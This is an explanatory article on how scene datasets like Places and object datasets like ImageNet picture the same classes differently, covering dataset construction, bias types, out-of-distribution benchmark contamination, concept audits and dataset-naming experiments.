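# How scene and object datasets picture the same class differently, and what that does to readings of image classifiers

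## How scene and object datasets are made, and why one class name can mean two sets of pictures

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a name from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A computer adjusts their numerical settings over many passes through a collection of labelled photographs, until their answers mostly match the labels. The collection therefore strongly affects what each name comes to mean. The two most important collections have been ImageNet, whose labels mainly name things, such as a teapot or a beagle, and Places, whose labels name surroundings, such as a kitchen or a canyon. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Zhou, 2018) describes Places as the only dataset besides ImageNet on which people could train modern networks from scratch. Matched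 pairs of networks are still available. For example, MathWorks' *Deep Learning Toolbox Model for Places365-GoogLeNet Network*, updated in November 2025, has the same architecture as the well-known ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet but different training pictures.

Each label in a scene-centric dataset names the place or environment a picture shows, while each label in an object-centric dataset names one main thing in the picture. Many class names appear in both kinds of dataset, often with rather different pictures, so what a network learns about a class from one kind can fit the other badly. A researcher who later inspects the network may find that a class seems to stand for something strange. The source could be the network, the pictures used to train it, or the pictures used to inspect it.

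### What a classifier computes

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A unit is one channel or neuron in a layer, and its output for an image is its activation. In the convolutional networks used in most of this research, a channel applies one small pattern detector at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of values, which researchers usually reduce to a single number by taking the average or the maximum. Zhou found units in lower layers that respond to edges or textures and units in higher layers that respond to things with names, such as bicycle wheels and dogs' heads.

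The last layer has one output for each class. That output is the logit, the score a class receives before the network turns scores into probabilities. If z(c) is the logit of class c, the usual conversion is

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(k),

where the sum runs over every class k in the list. Only the differences between logits affect the result. Training therefore rewards whatever separates a class from the others in the list, and a different list can reward different features of the same pictures.

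The phrase "top class" has two senses. The top class of an image is the class with the highest logit for that image, so finding it takes one network and one photograph. The top class of a unit depends on a whole set of labelled images as well. A researcher runs the set through the network, averages the unit's activation over the images of each class, and picks the class with the highest average. In symbols, for a unit u and an image set D, it is the class c that maximizes

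(1/|D(c)|) Σ a(u, x),

where D(c) is the part of D labelled c, a(u, x) is the activation of u for image x, and the sum runs over the images in D(c). The set D is the probe dataset. Its labels supply the candidate names, so a unit in an ImageNet-trained network can have a Places category as its top class, and another probe dataset can give the same unit another top class.

### How Places was built

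The class names in Places come from SUN (Scene UNderstanding), an earlier and smaller scene-centric dataset. According to *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), the SUN team searched WordNet, a lexical database of English, for terms that could complete phrases such as "I am in a place", and selected 70,000. The team merged synonyms, which reduced the list to about 900 categories, and split words that covered different environments, so the inside and the outside of a church became separate classes. Places kept the list and its limit to spaces that a human body would fit into, which include closets and showers. Because each term had to fit a phrase like "I am in a place", the definition of every class includes an observer.

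Zhou and colleagues combined each scene name with 696 common English adjectives, such as "messy", "sunny" and "desolate", and searched for the combinations on Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr. The searches returned about 60 million images. *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, an earlier paper on the project by Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, gives two reasons for the adjectives. They bring in more images than ImageNet has, and the images look more varied.

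Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then sorted the results. Each worker read the definition of one category, looked at right and wrong examples, and went through 750 downloaded photographs, answering yes or no to a question such as "is this a living room scene?" The team mixed in 60 control images from SUN with known answers, half of them "yes", and discarded any batch that scored below 90% on these controls. In the first round the default answer was "no", because experience with SUN suggested that more than half the downloads would be wrong. In the second round the default was "yes", and workers removed a further 25.4%. This left 7,076,580 photographs in 476 categories.

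Another 53 million downloaded images had no label, including good pictures found under the wrong search term, such as a bedroom found by a search for living rooms. The team trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on 1,000 images from each of 413 categories. It classified only 32% of its validation images correctly. For categories that were short of pictures, the team sent the workers the images that AlexNet had scored above 0.8, and their checking added about 3 million photographs. Over a quarter of the full Places database therefore consists of pictures that an earlier classifier had scored as clear examples of their class, which may have made the pictures in those classes a little more uniform than those on the web.

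The last step dealt with class names that were too close in meaning. The team merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, such as "garbage dump" and "landfill", and identified 53 other pairs that workers kept confusing. Pictures of canyons had ended up under "mountain", and jacuzzis under "indoor swimming pool". Workers then sorted the images from these confused pairs into one class, the other, or neither. *Places* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2017), the final version of the paper, argues that choosing between two classes gives a human observer a clearer boundary than deciding whether an image belongs to a single class, and is closer to what a classifier has to do. The finished database holds 10,624,928 images in 434 categories.

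Most later work uses Places365-Standard, a subset drawn from the 365 categories with more than 4,000 images each. It has 1,803,460 training images (3,068 to 5,000 per class), plus 50 validation and 900 test images per class.

### How ImageNet was built

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) also started from WordNet, but didn't use a phrase about being somewhere. WordNet groups synonyms into "synsets", one for each meaning, so a word with two meanings gives two classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which is both a bird and a machine. The first version of ImageNet covered twelve branches of WordNet, with 5,247 synsets and 3.2 million images. Eleven branches covered kinds of animal, plant or artefact, and only "geological formation" named anything like a place. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky,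 Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full ImageNet had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014.

The team used the synonyms in each synset as search queries. Where WordNet's definition contained the word for the parent category, they also searched with that word added, as in "whippet dog" for "whippet". They then translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that this step already limits each photograph to one possible label, the synset behind its query, which can then only be accepted or rejected.

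Workers, again on Mechanical Turk, saw a definition and a set of candidate images and verified whether each image "contains objects of the synset". Several people voted on each image, with more votes for harder classes. Deng and colleagues mention five votes for a Burmese cat and far fewer for a cat. An independent group then checked 80 synsets and found 99.7% of the labels correct, but this figure measures only whether the named object is in the image. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* stresses that nobody offered the workers an alternative name. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it could pass as "desk" or "desktop computer", depending on which search had found it.

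ImageNet photographs often show a single large thing in the middle, probably because of how the images were searched for more than because of the question workers answered. Asking whether an image contains an object allows more varied framing than asking what the whole scene is, and Deng and colleagues encouraged workers to accept images regardless of clutter or occlusion. Search engines, however, commonly return "iconic" images, according to Zhou and colleagues' 2017 paper, which adds that COCO, a dataset of objects in everyday settings, was collected mainly from Flickr to get fewer of them. How large and how central ImageNet's objects are has to be measured, and Russakovsky and colleagues dispute part of the criticism.

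Few classifiers are trained on the full ImageNet. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the benchmark from a 2012 competition. This benchmark, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation images. The choice of classes shifted the dataset further towards objects. In 2011 the competition's organizers added a task in which programs had to draw a box around the named thing, and they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" because these were hard to localize. In 2012 they replaced 90 more classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Some place names remained, including "barbershop", "church", "restaurant" and "valley".

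Scene and object datasets share enough categories to be compared class by class. The 2014 paper on Places found that 128 of the 205 scene categories in its benchmark also appear in the full ImageNet, 88 of them with at least 1,000 images there.

### What "elevator" names in each dataset

Open English Wordnet, a current edition of the database, defines an elevator as a lifting device with a platform or cage that moves up and down a shaft. Someone checking photographs against this definition would look for a machine. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with Places, where the meaning depends on where the observer stands: in front of the elevator door, inside the elevator, or in the elevator lobby. The SUN scene list published by MIT CSAIL has separate entries for the door, the interior and the shaft.

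The pictures under these names have little in common. A picture taken inside the cabin shows three close walls and a panel of buttons. A picture of a lobby shows a room with carpet and perhaps a plant, and the closed doors may be the only visible part of the elevator. Any of these pictures might count as containing an elevator, so a single object class can include them all, while the scene labels separate them.

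"Elevator" is a class in the full ImageNet but not in ImageNet-1K, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no logit for it. The split between indoor and outdoor scenes affects more classes. Zhou and colleagues note that many ImageNet categories, such as "ice-skating rink", do not separate the two, whereas Places does, because an indoor and an outdoor rink may serve different functions. ImageNet-1K also has a single class for "church". If its training images include both naves and steeples, the network has to give the same label to pictures that look very little alike. The SUN scheme gives them different labels.

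### Three kinds of bias

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, asked why recognition programs did so much worse on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, and named four likely causes: selection, capture, category or label, and negative set. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, use three causes, which is more convenient if the choice of image source counts as part of capture.

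*Capture bias* means that a dataset's images tend to share the same viewpoint, distance, framing, lighting or image source. Torralba and Efros found that almost all the mugs returned by an image search for "mug" had the handle on the right.

*Label bias* is a difference between datasets in what a class name covers. Tommasi and colleagues observe that similar images can have different names, and images that look nothing alike can share a name.

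*Negative-set bias* is a difference between datasets in the other classes that a classifier must distinguish from a given class. Torralba and Efros give the example of boats. Photographs of boats nearly always include water, so a classifier can do well on "boat" by detecting water unless the training set also has rivers and lakes without boats.

An invented example with elevators shows how capture bias, label bias and negative-set bias differ. Suppose two datasets both define "elevator" as a set of elevator doors seen from outside. One contains catalogue photographs taken head-on, with the doors filling the frame, and the other contains snapshots taken from across a hotel lobby. This difference in how the same class is photographed is capture bias. Now suppose one dataset also counts cabin interiors as elevators, while the other gives them a separate class. The same photograph of a cabin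 then gets a different label in each dataset. This is label bias, and changing the camera or distance would not remove it. Finally, suppose both datasets contain the same elevator photographs under the same definition, but their other classes differ. If the other classes are things like teapots and beagles, two steel panels with a seam down the middle are enough to identify an elevator. If they include "elevator lobby" and "corridor", the same panels also appear in the background of other classes, so the classifier has to use how much of the frame they fill. This is negative-set bias, and nobody could detect it from the elevator pictures alone.

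Tommasi and colleagues describe these kinds of bias in statistical terms, with x as an image and y as its label. Capture bias mainly changes the marginal distribution P(x), that is, which images occur. Label bias and negative-set bias concern the conditional distribution P(y | x), or which label goes with a given image. In principle, a network that represents images well enough can overcome capture bias by ignoring distance and lighting, but it cannot match the labels of two datasets that give the same photograph different names. Torralba and Efros similarly blame the dataset rather than the algorithm, since no reasonable algorithm will label the side view of a family sedan a car if the dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car.

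Places and ImageNet differ in their search terms, definitions and lists of rival classes, so a mismatch on one shared name rarely has a single cause. The probe dataset adds its own biases. For example, a researcher might run Places photographs through a network trained on ImageNet-1K and find a unit whose top class is "elevator door", although the network has no such class. The unit may be a quirk of that one network, in which case it should disappear when the network is retrained on the same pictures from a different random start. It may instead reflect the training pictures, since ImageNet-1K has classes for refrigerators, wardrobes and vending machines, which are all upright boxes with flat fronts. Similar units should then appear in retrained networks and fade when those pictures are removed from the training set. Or the name may come from the probe dataset. Places has no class for refrigerators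 because they aren't scenes, so "elevator door" may be the nearest label available. In that case, switching to a probe dataset of objects would change the unit's top class without any change to the network.

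## What inspection of the images shows

Some differences between scene and object datasets are visible before anyone trains a classifier. Researchers have asked people to compare the pictures, measured the boxes that annotators drew around objects, and searched Places photographs for things on ImageNet's class list. Inspecting the images shows what a network could have learned from a dataset, but not whether the network learned it. It also shows what the inputs contain when a researcher uses the dataset to probe a network.

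### How varied the pictures of one class are

Zhou and colleagues compared Places with SUN and the full ImageNet on the 88 scene classes that all three share, to find out which dataset shows a class in the most varied way. Nobody has a good absolute measure of how alike two photographs are, but people agree fairly well on which of several pairs is the most alike. The team therefore defined diversity by comparison. Take two random images a₁ and a₂ from dataset A and two random images b₁ and b₂ from dataset B, and let d be the visual distance between two images. The diversity of A relative to B is

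Div_B(A) = 1 − P( d(a₁, a₂) < d(b₁, b₂) ).

If A is the more varied dataset, a random pair from A will seldom look more alike than a random pair from B, so the probability is small and the score is high. The idea comes from the Simpson index in ecology, which is the probability that two random individuals belong to the same species. With a third dataset C, the pair from A has to beat both of the others:

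Div_{B,C}(A) = 1 − P( d(a₁, a₂) < min( d(b₁, b₂), d(c₁, c₂) ) ).

Workers on Mechanical Turk judged the distances between images. Each trial showed 12 pairs of images of one class, four from each dataset, and the worker picked the pair whose two images were most similar. With only one pair per dataset, there would often have been no similar pair to pick. The team ran 40 trials per class with two workers on each, for a total of 7,040 choices over the 88 classes.

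The workers chose a Places pair in 17% of trials, an ImageNet pair in 33% and a SUN pair in 50%. Each dataset's diversity score is 1 minus its share, which gives 0.83 for Places, 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.50 for SUN. Because every trial has exactly one winning pair, equally diverse datasets would each win a third of the trials and score 0.67. ImageNet got that score, with Places above it and SUN below it by about the same amount.

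Places and SUN are both scene-centric, but Places had the most variety within a class and SUN the least, so variety does not distinguish scene datasets from object datasets. The difference more likely comes from how each team collected its images. Zhou and colleagues describe most SUN images as prototypical of their class, whereas the Places team used hundreds of adjectives in its searches. The gaps in variety were widest for playgrounds, verandas and waiting rooms. The Places images in the test came from the first version of the database, before the team used a classifier to find more images, so the 0.83 may not hold for the finished version.

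Zhou and colleagues also measured density, meaning how close an image's near neighbours are. They paired each randomly chosen image with its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same dataset, using a simple numerical summary of layout, and skipped the first four to avoid near-duplicates. Average density was about equal across the three datasets. Places therefore seems to contain a wider variety of images without leaving them more isolated, although its larger number of images may also make a close neighbour easier to find.

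Both experiments compare only pairs from the same dataset, so two datasets could get identical scores even if one showed every playground from the gate and the other showed close-ups of slides. Finding that kind of difference requires measuring what is in the frame.

### How large and how central the objects are

In *Scene recognition with CNNs*, Herranz, Jiang and Li (2018) compared ImageNet-1K with SUN397, a 397-class benchmark drawn from SUN. Using the images in each dataset in which people had outlined and named objects, they measured the size of each object relative to the frame and the number of objects per picture. ImageNet objects were mostly large and often covered the whole image. An ImageNet picture usually had one big object, while a SUN picture typically had many much smaller ones.

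The difference in object size is easier to trust than the difference in object count. ImageNet's annotators drew boxes around the object named by the label, so a photograph of a teapot on a crowded table may have just one box. If SUN's annotators outlined whatever they saw, the difference in count partly reflects their different instructions. Size also matters more for recognition, and Herranz and colleagues went on to test how well networks trained on each kind of dataset recognize objects at different scales.

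A later audit puts numbers on ImageNet itself. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, gave every ImageNet-1K class two scores based on its boxes. The size score is the average of

(box height × box width) / (image height × image width),

and the centredness score is the average of 1 minus the distance between the centre of the box and the centre of the image, where the distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. Most classes turned out to be highly centred, with a size score of about 0.5, and objects were rarely in the corners. A box also takes in the background around a thin or slanted object, so the object itself fills somewhat less than half the picture. The boxes seem reliable. When the team had a separate detection model draw its own, the two sets overlapped by about 87% on average.

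The "toyshop" class, which is a place rather than an object, scored highest for both size and centredness. Its box presumably covers nearly the whole photograph. Balance beams had the smallest boxes, and volleyballs were the least centred, probably because pictures of volleyballs usually show a game. ImageNet is object-centric on the whole, but some of its classes are pictured much as they would be in a scene dataset.

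A classifier can learn such a class from its surroundings. To check this, Fatima and colleagues erased the labelled object from each validation image, filled the hole with plausible background, and ran a strong classifier, ConvNeXt-Base, on the results. It still often classified images from classes such as "snorkel", "bobsled" and "volleyball" correctly. Across all classes, accuracy without the object tended to be higher for classes whose objects are normally small and off-centre. The correlation was weak, which is unsurprising because classes differ so much in how hard they are to recognize.

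The team then tested classifiers on objects moved and resized from their usual position and size. They cut out the contents of each box, shrank them to one of three sizes, and pasted them into the centre or the top right corner of a 224 × 224 pixel background. The background was either the image's own, with the object erased, or one from another class. An answer counted as correct if it named the pasted object. On ordinary validation images, ConvNeXt-Base scores 85.9% and ResNet-50, an older network, scores 80.2%.

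| Model | Pasted object's share of the frame | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
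| ResNet-50 | 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Object size matters far more than position. On another class's background, shrinking a central object from a quarter of the frame to a sixteenth lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 47 percentage points, while moving the larger object into the corner lowers it by about 7. The background also lowers accuracy more when the object is small. In a harder version of the test, the team pasted dogs and a box turtle onto backgrounds from classes like "snorkel" and "bobsled". With the smallest objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base got 1% right and ResNet-50 got none.

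Some of these losses come from the editing. An object shrunk to 56 pixels across has lost detail, and a pasted rectangle has edges that no real photograph has. There is better evidence that the training pictures also contribute. When Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on pasted images with equal numbers of every size, position and background type, its accuracy on the hardest combination rose from 6.8% to 54.5%. This suggests that the network could learn to recognize small objects in corners, but that ordinary ImageNet training had rarely required it. Part of the gain may only reflect the network adapting to pasted rectangles.

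Standard data augmentation did not solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern mix of random distortions did better than a plain one on ordinary images, but worse on objects of every size placed in the corner of a background from another class.

If small objects in scene photographs have the same effect, an ImageNet classifier shown a street or a kitchen from Places will often respond more to the surroundings than to any one object. A researcher who assumes its output describes an object in the picture could easily be misled.

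### Shared names and shared contents

How much ImageNet-1K and Places overlap depends on whether one compares their class lists or their photographs. Even counts based on the class lists differ. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, found 18 classes common to ImageNet-1K and the 434-class version of Places. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found 32 in common with Places365. The 365 classes are a selection from the 434, so the count should have gone down. The difference must therefore come from how each team matched the names.

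Recalcati and colleagues found that matching classes by name missed "shoe shop" and "home theater" because one dataset used an underscore where the other used a space, and missed "carousel" because of a variant spelling. They also matched classes by meaning, using distances between terms in WordNet, and counted 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet-1K classes as shared, depending on the cut-off. When they sorted the classes by hand and included objects typical of a Places scene, they counted 356, more than a third of ImageNet-1K. Their example is a photograph of a bedroom, which ImageNet may label "bed" and Places "bedroom"; both labels are correct, but comparing names would not pair them.

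The photographs themselves overlap even more. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from a set of 9,822 Places images that many researchers treat as containing nothing from ImageNet-1K. They found an ImageNet-1K object in 59.5% of the images they could judge. Given the sample size, the true share for the set is probably within about five points of this figure. The share may well be higher across Places as a whole, because Huang and Li built the set from 50 Places classes they picked for being absent from ImageNet-1K.

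Bitterwolf and colleagues divide the cases into two kinds. In categorical contamination, the Places class itself falls under an ImageNet class. Every hayfield contains hay, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. "Cornfield" falls under "corn", and a lagoon is a kind of "seashore" or "lakeshore". Comparing the meanings of the class names in the two lists could have caught these cases. In incidental contamination, the class names are unrelated, but an ImageNet object happens to be in the picture, such as a pole beside a desert road. Comparing class names would not reveal the pole, because only some desert roads have one.

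The 59.5% counts an image with a distant pole the same as one filled with hay, because the team defines an image as unfamiliar only if it contains no ImageNet-1K object, even in the background. This definition considers a picture's contents, which are what matter for reading a network's units. A unit in an ImageNet-trained network whose top class in Places is "hayfield" could simply be a hay detector. The desert road with the distant pole could still be called unfamiliar in composition to a classifier trained on large central objects, since its training images would not have shown a pole that small.

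### How hidden objects distort tests on unfamiliar pictures

Researchers mainly use the 50-class set to test out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing that an input belongs to none of the classes a network was trained to recognize. The simplest detector accepts an image as familiar if the classifier's highest class probability is above a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of genuine ImageNet images, then measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of supposedly unfamiliar images it also accepts.

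The desert road image shows how the test can penalize a network for correctly recognizing an object. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two networks on it. The stronger one, a Vision Transformer, recognizes the pole and gives it a high probability, so the detector accepts the image and the test records an error. The weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and gives no class a high probability, so the image is rejected, which the test counts as correct. Even a detector that accepted every picture containing an ImageNet object, and no others, would appear to fail on more than half of the set.

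To measure the effect, the team removed the images with ImageNet objects from their sample and repeated the test. For the Vision Transformer, the simple detector's false-positive rate fell by 19.6 percentage points. The rate fell by 26.3 points for a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes. The overlap had therefore made both methods look worse than they were, and had made the second method's advantage look smaller.

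*COSTARR* (2025), which introduces another detection method, supports this. It examines the Places images that its method accepted and a rival method rejected, all of which the benchmark counts as errors by the new method. Every one visibly overlapped with ImageNet training pictures. Finding such overlap helps the paper's case for its method, but the paper prints the images side by side so that readers can judge for themselves.

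Bitterwolf and colleagues offer a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each image by eye and left out any in which they were unsure whether an ImageNet object was visible. Only three of the 64 classes come from Places. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces another dataset for such tests, repeats the criticism of the older sets and mentions NINCO as one of two proposed remedies. The Places images are still in use, however. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) describes them as filtered to remove overlap in meaning with ImageNet, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses them for their "strong semantic contrast" with object-centric data.

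Places contains many pictures of ImageNet classes, but even a set cleaned of such pictures has a weakness if it comes from another collection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that a detector can exploit differences in how the two collections look. It may reject a Places photograph because of capture bias rather than because of what the photograph shows. The paper proposes finding unfamiliar pictures within ImageNet instead. Its benchmark starts from 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images, about 5%, to which a recent relabelling assigned none of the 1,000 classes.

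### Auditing a dataset through a model's features

Three people can check 400 images by eye, but not the more than one million in ImageNet-1K. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses models to inspect them instead. It runs the ImageNet-1K training images through CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. A second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, then learns to rebuild CLIP's internal features from 32,768 components, using only a few for each part of an image. Many components respond to one recognizable thing, such as graffiti or a beach. Choi and Lim kept 3,103 of the components and had a language model name each one from the images that activated it most.

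For each class, the method then separates the concepts that define the class from those that merely accompany it. Suppose s is CLIP's similarity score between an image and the class name. The method computes s for the whole image, for the image with the concept's region masked out, and for that region alone. The alignment score is the average of two ratios over the images of the class:

A = ½ · ( s(whole) / s(region removed) + s(region only) / s(whole) ).

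One image from the class "freight car" scores 0.25. Masking the freight train lowers the score to 0.20, and keeping only the train raises it to 0.27, so A is about 1.17. Masking the colourful graffiti hardly changes the score, and the graffiti alone scores lower than the whole image. The method therefore classifies the train as a target concept and the graffiti as context. A context concept that is unusually strong across the images of a class counts as a bias.

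"Bias" here means only that something is common in pictures of a class but unnecessary for recognizing it. Real freight cars often have graffiti, so the dataset may be showing them quite fairly. It more clearly misrepresents leatherback sea turtles, which spend nearly all their lives at sea. About 75% of their ImageNet pictures show them on beaches and only 15% underwater, a capture bias that arises because photographers mostly encounter them on land. The method found similar biases in scene classes, such as a link between "ice skating rink" and New York City.

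The audit may be circular, because CLIP both supplies the features and determines which of them matter to a class. If CLIP has learned to associate albatrosses with the sea, the sea might count as part of the albatross class, and the audit would miss that bias. Choi and Lim tested this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP similarity was higher with the ocean background (0.281 against 0.252). But the alignment score, which depends on how the similarity changes when a concept is removed or isolated, was still higher for "seabird" (1.05 and 1.15 on the two backgrounds) than for "ocean" (0.83 and 0.88). This is reassuring, but the test covered only one bird and a mild bias.

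The other checks vary in how independent they are of CLIP. The best use labels made by people. On six datasets with human labels for features such as objects, backgrounds and facial features, single components predicted the labels with an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.72 out of 1. They did worse on textures (0.57) and emotions (0.55). The method also found the known biases in two standard test datasets every time, and in a harder one 73% to 74% of the time. By contrast, the reported correlation of 0.71 between the components and CLIP's similarity scores is circular, because it checks CLIP against itself. Choi and Lim also repeated the sorting of concepts with three CLIP models trained on different data, and agreement was high (0.875 out of 1). But all three models learned from captioned images, so they could share the same weaknesses.

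So the method is not circular when it reports that something is in the pictures, because people can look and check. It is less reliable on what is essential to a class, and least reliable on what is missing, since it cannot report a concept that CLIP does not represent. In *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison*, van Noord (2023) describes the general problem that nobody has a true list of a dataset's visual contents to score an audit against. His partial solution is to learn one set of concepts from two datasets together. If a concept appears in only one of them, its absence from the other means more, because the method was able to detect it in the first. He tested this on ImageNet and PASS, a dataset built to contain no people. Concepts involving people should therefore appear only in ImageNet, as "wedding" did. The same design would suit a comparison of ImageNet with Places.

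An audit through CLIP also describes the pictures as CLIP represents them, and a classifier trained on ImageNet may use them differently. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's validation images into four groups, by whether the class's target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and tested 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower again when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. Concepts found with CLIP therefore do predict where other networks fail. Still, a turtle photographed away from the beach may also be smaller or partly hidden by water, and grouping existing photographs cannot separate these possible causes of error.

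## Tests with classifiers trained on one dataset and tried on another

Researchers have used two kinds of test to find out whether the differences between datasets matter to a classifier. In a dataset-naming test, they train a classifier to guess which dataset a photograph came from. This test needs no class labels, and high accuracy means that the datasets differ in some way the classifier can detect. In a cross-dataset test, they train a classifier on one dataset and measure its accuracy on another, using the classes the two datasets share. This test requires matching classes, but it measures much more directly whether a class learned from one kind of picture fits another kind.

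### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros introduced the naming test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset!". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements of an image, such as its edge directions. The best version named the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing. It tended to confuse scene-centric datasets with one another, and object-centric ones with one another.

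Part of this could reflect subject matter, since a collection with many street views is easy to tell from a collection with many animals. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the photographs in five datasets, which removed most of the background. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing, so the datasets differed even within the same class. Caltech101 mostly had side views, ImageNet tended towards racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

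Tommasi and colleagues controlled for subject matter more broadly. They used 40 classes shared by SUN and three object collections (ImageNet, Caltech256 and images from Bing searches), with equal numbers of images per class so that the classifier could not benefit from one dataset having more dogs or bathtubs. They described each image with either an older, hand-designed summary of local edges or the activations in a late layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. SUN was easy to separate from the object collections with either description. The object collections were harder to tell apart from each other, although the AlexNet activations helped. A scene dataset therefore looks different from object datasets even when both contain the same classes in the same proportions.

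These early tests used small samples and simple classifiers. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and a million training images per dataset. They wanted a hard task, so they left out datasets about one kind of subject, including Places. Their main test used three large web collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned web images) and DataComp (image-text pairs from a web crawl). A ConvNeXt network identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. With ImageNet in place of DataComp, the network reached 92.7%.

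The network had not just memorized its training images. When Liu and He split YFCC at random into three fake "datasets", a network could memorize the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. They also repeated the test on the real datasets, using images with distorted colours, added noise, blur or reduced resolution. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, and they concluded that the network relied on more than low-level traces such as compression.

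### What the naming score measures

A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% on Liu and He's test, far above the human average. Either very small networks detect differences in content that people miss, or they use something other than content.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from each image and trained a new classifier on what was left. They used the same three web collections and a shorter training run, which gave 82.0% accuracy on unaltered images.

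| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects, without names | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map of what each pixel shows (wall, sky and so on) | 69.8% |
| Long caption written by a model | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
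| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

These numbers cannot be added up into shares, because the same difference can show up in several rows. A photograph of a beach, for example, has a typical colour, depth and caption. But in every row, the remaining information was enough to do better than guessing. Even the average colour was enough, mainly because YFCC photographs are darker.

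Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that naming tests mostly detect image resolution. The three collections contain images of different original sizes. Before training, a program resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, and enlarging a small picture leaves different traces from shrinking a big one. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe an image as a pair (s, n), where s is its content and n is everything else, such as resolution and compression. The best possible naming classifier chooses the dataset i with the highest

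p_i(s, n),

while a difference in content concerns only

p_i(s) = ∫ p_i(s, n) dn.

Two datasets can therefore be easy to tell apart even if they have the same distribution of content.

To test whether image size affected the networks' answers, researchers made 1,000 abstract textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained to name the dataset an image came from. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned 493 to 571 to CC. The textures contained no objects or scenes, so their size must have influenced the answers. When the researchers shrank every training image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

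They also trained networks on residual images, made by shrinking and re-enlarging each photograph and then subtracting one version from the other. Accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. This experiment is less convincing because a residual image shows where fine detail was lost, and much of that is along the edges of objects. Zeng and colleagues got 73% accuracy with outlines alone.

As an alternative measure, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by similarity, without using the dataset labels, and checked how well the groups matched the three collections. They used features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. The best match was 47%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so they conclude that the collections differ little in content. But clustering can miss a real difference in content because it follows the largest differences among the images.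 Those may be between portraits and landscapes, which all three collections contain. If one collection has more landscapes than another, the groups would still match the collections only loosely.

Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives stronger evidence that content matters. They had an image generator draw a new picture from each of their one-sentence captions, then trained a classifier on the pictures to identify which dataset each caption came from. It got 58.1% right. The same generator made all the pictures, so traces of the original resolution could not have survived. Resolution probably explains a good part of the 84.7%, and content explains much of the rest. The balance may differ in other fields. In chest X-rays, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes a classifier's ability to identify the dataset mainly to pixel intensity and texture rather than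 anatomy.

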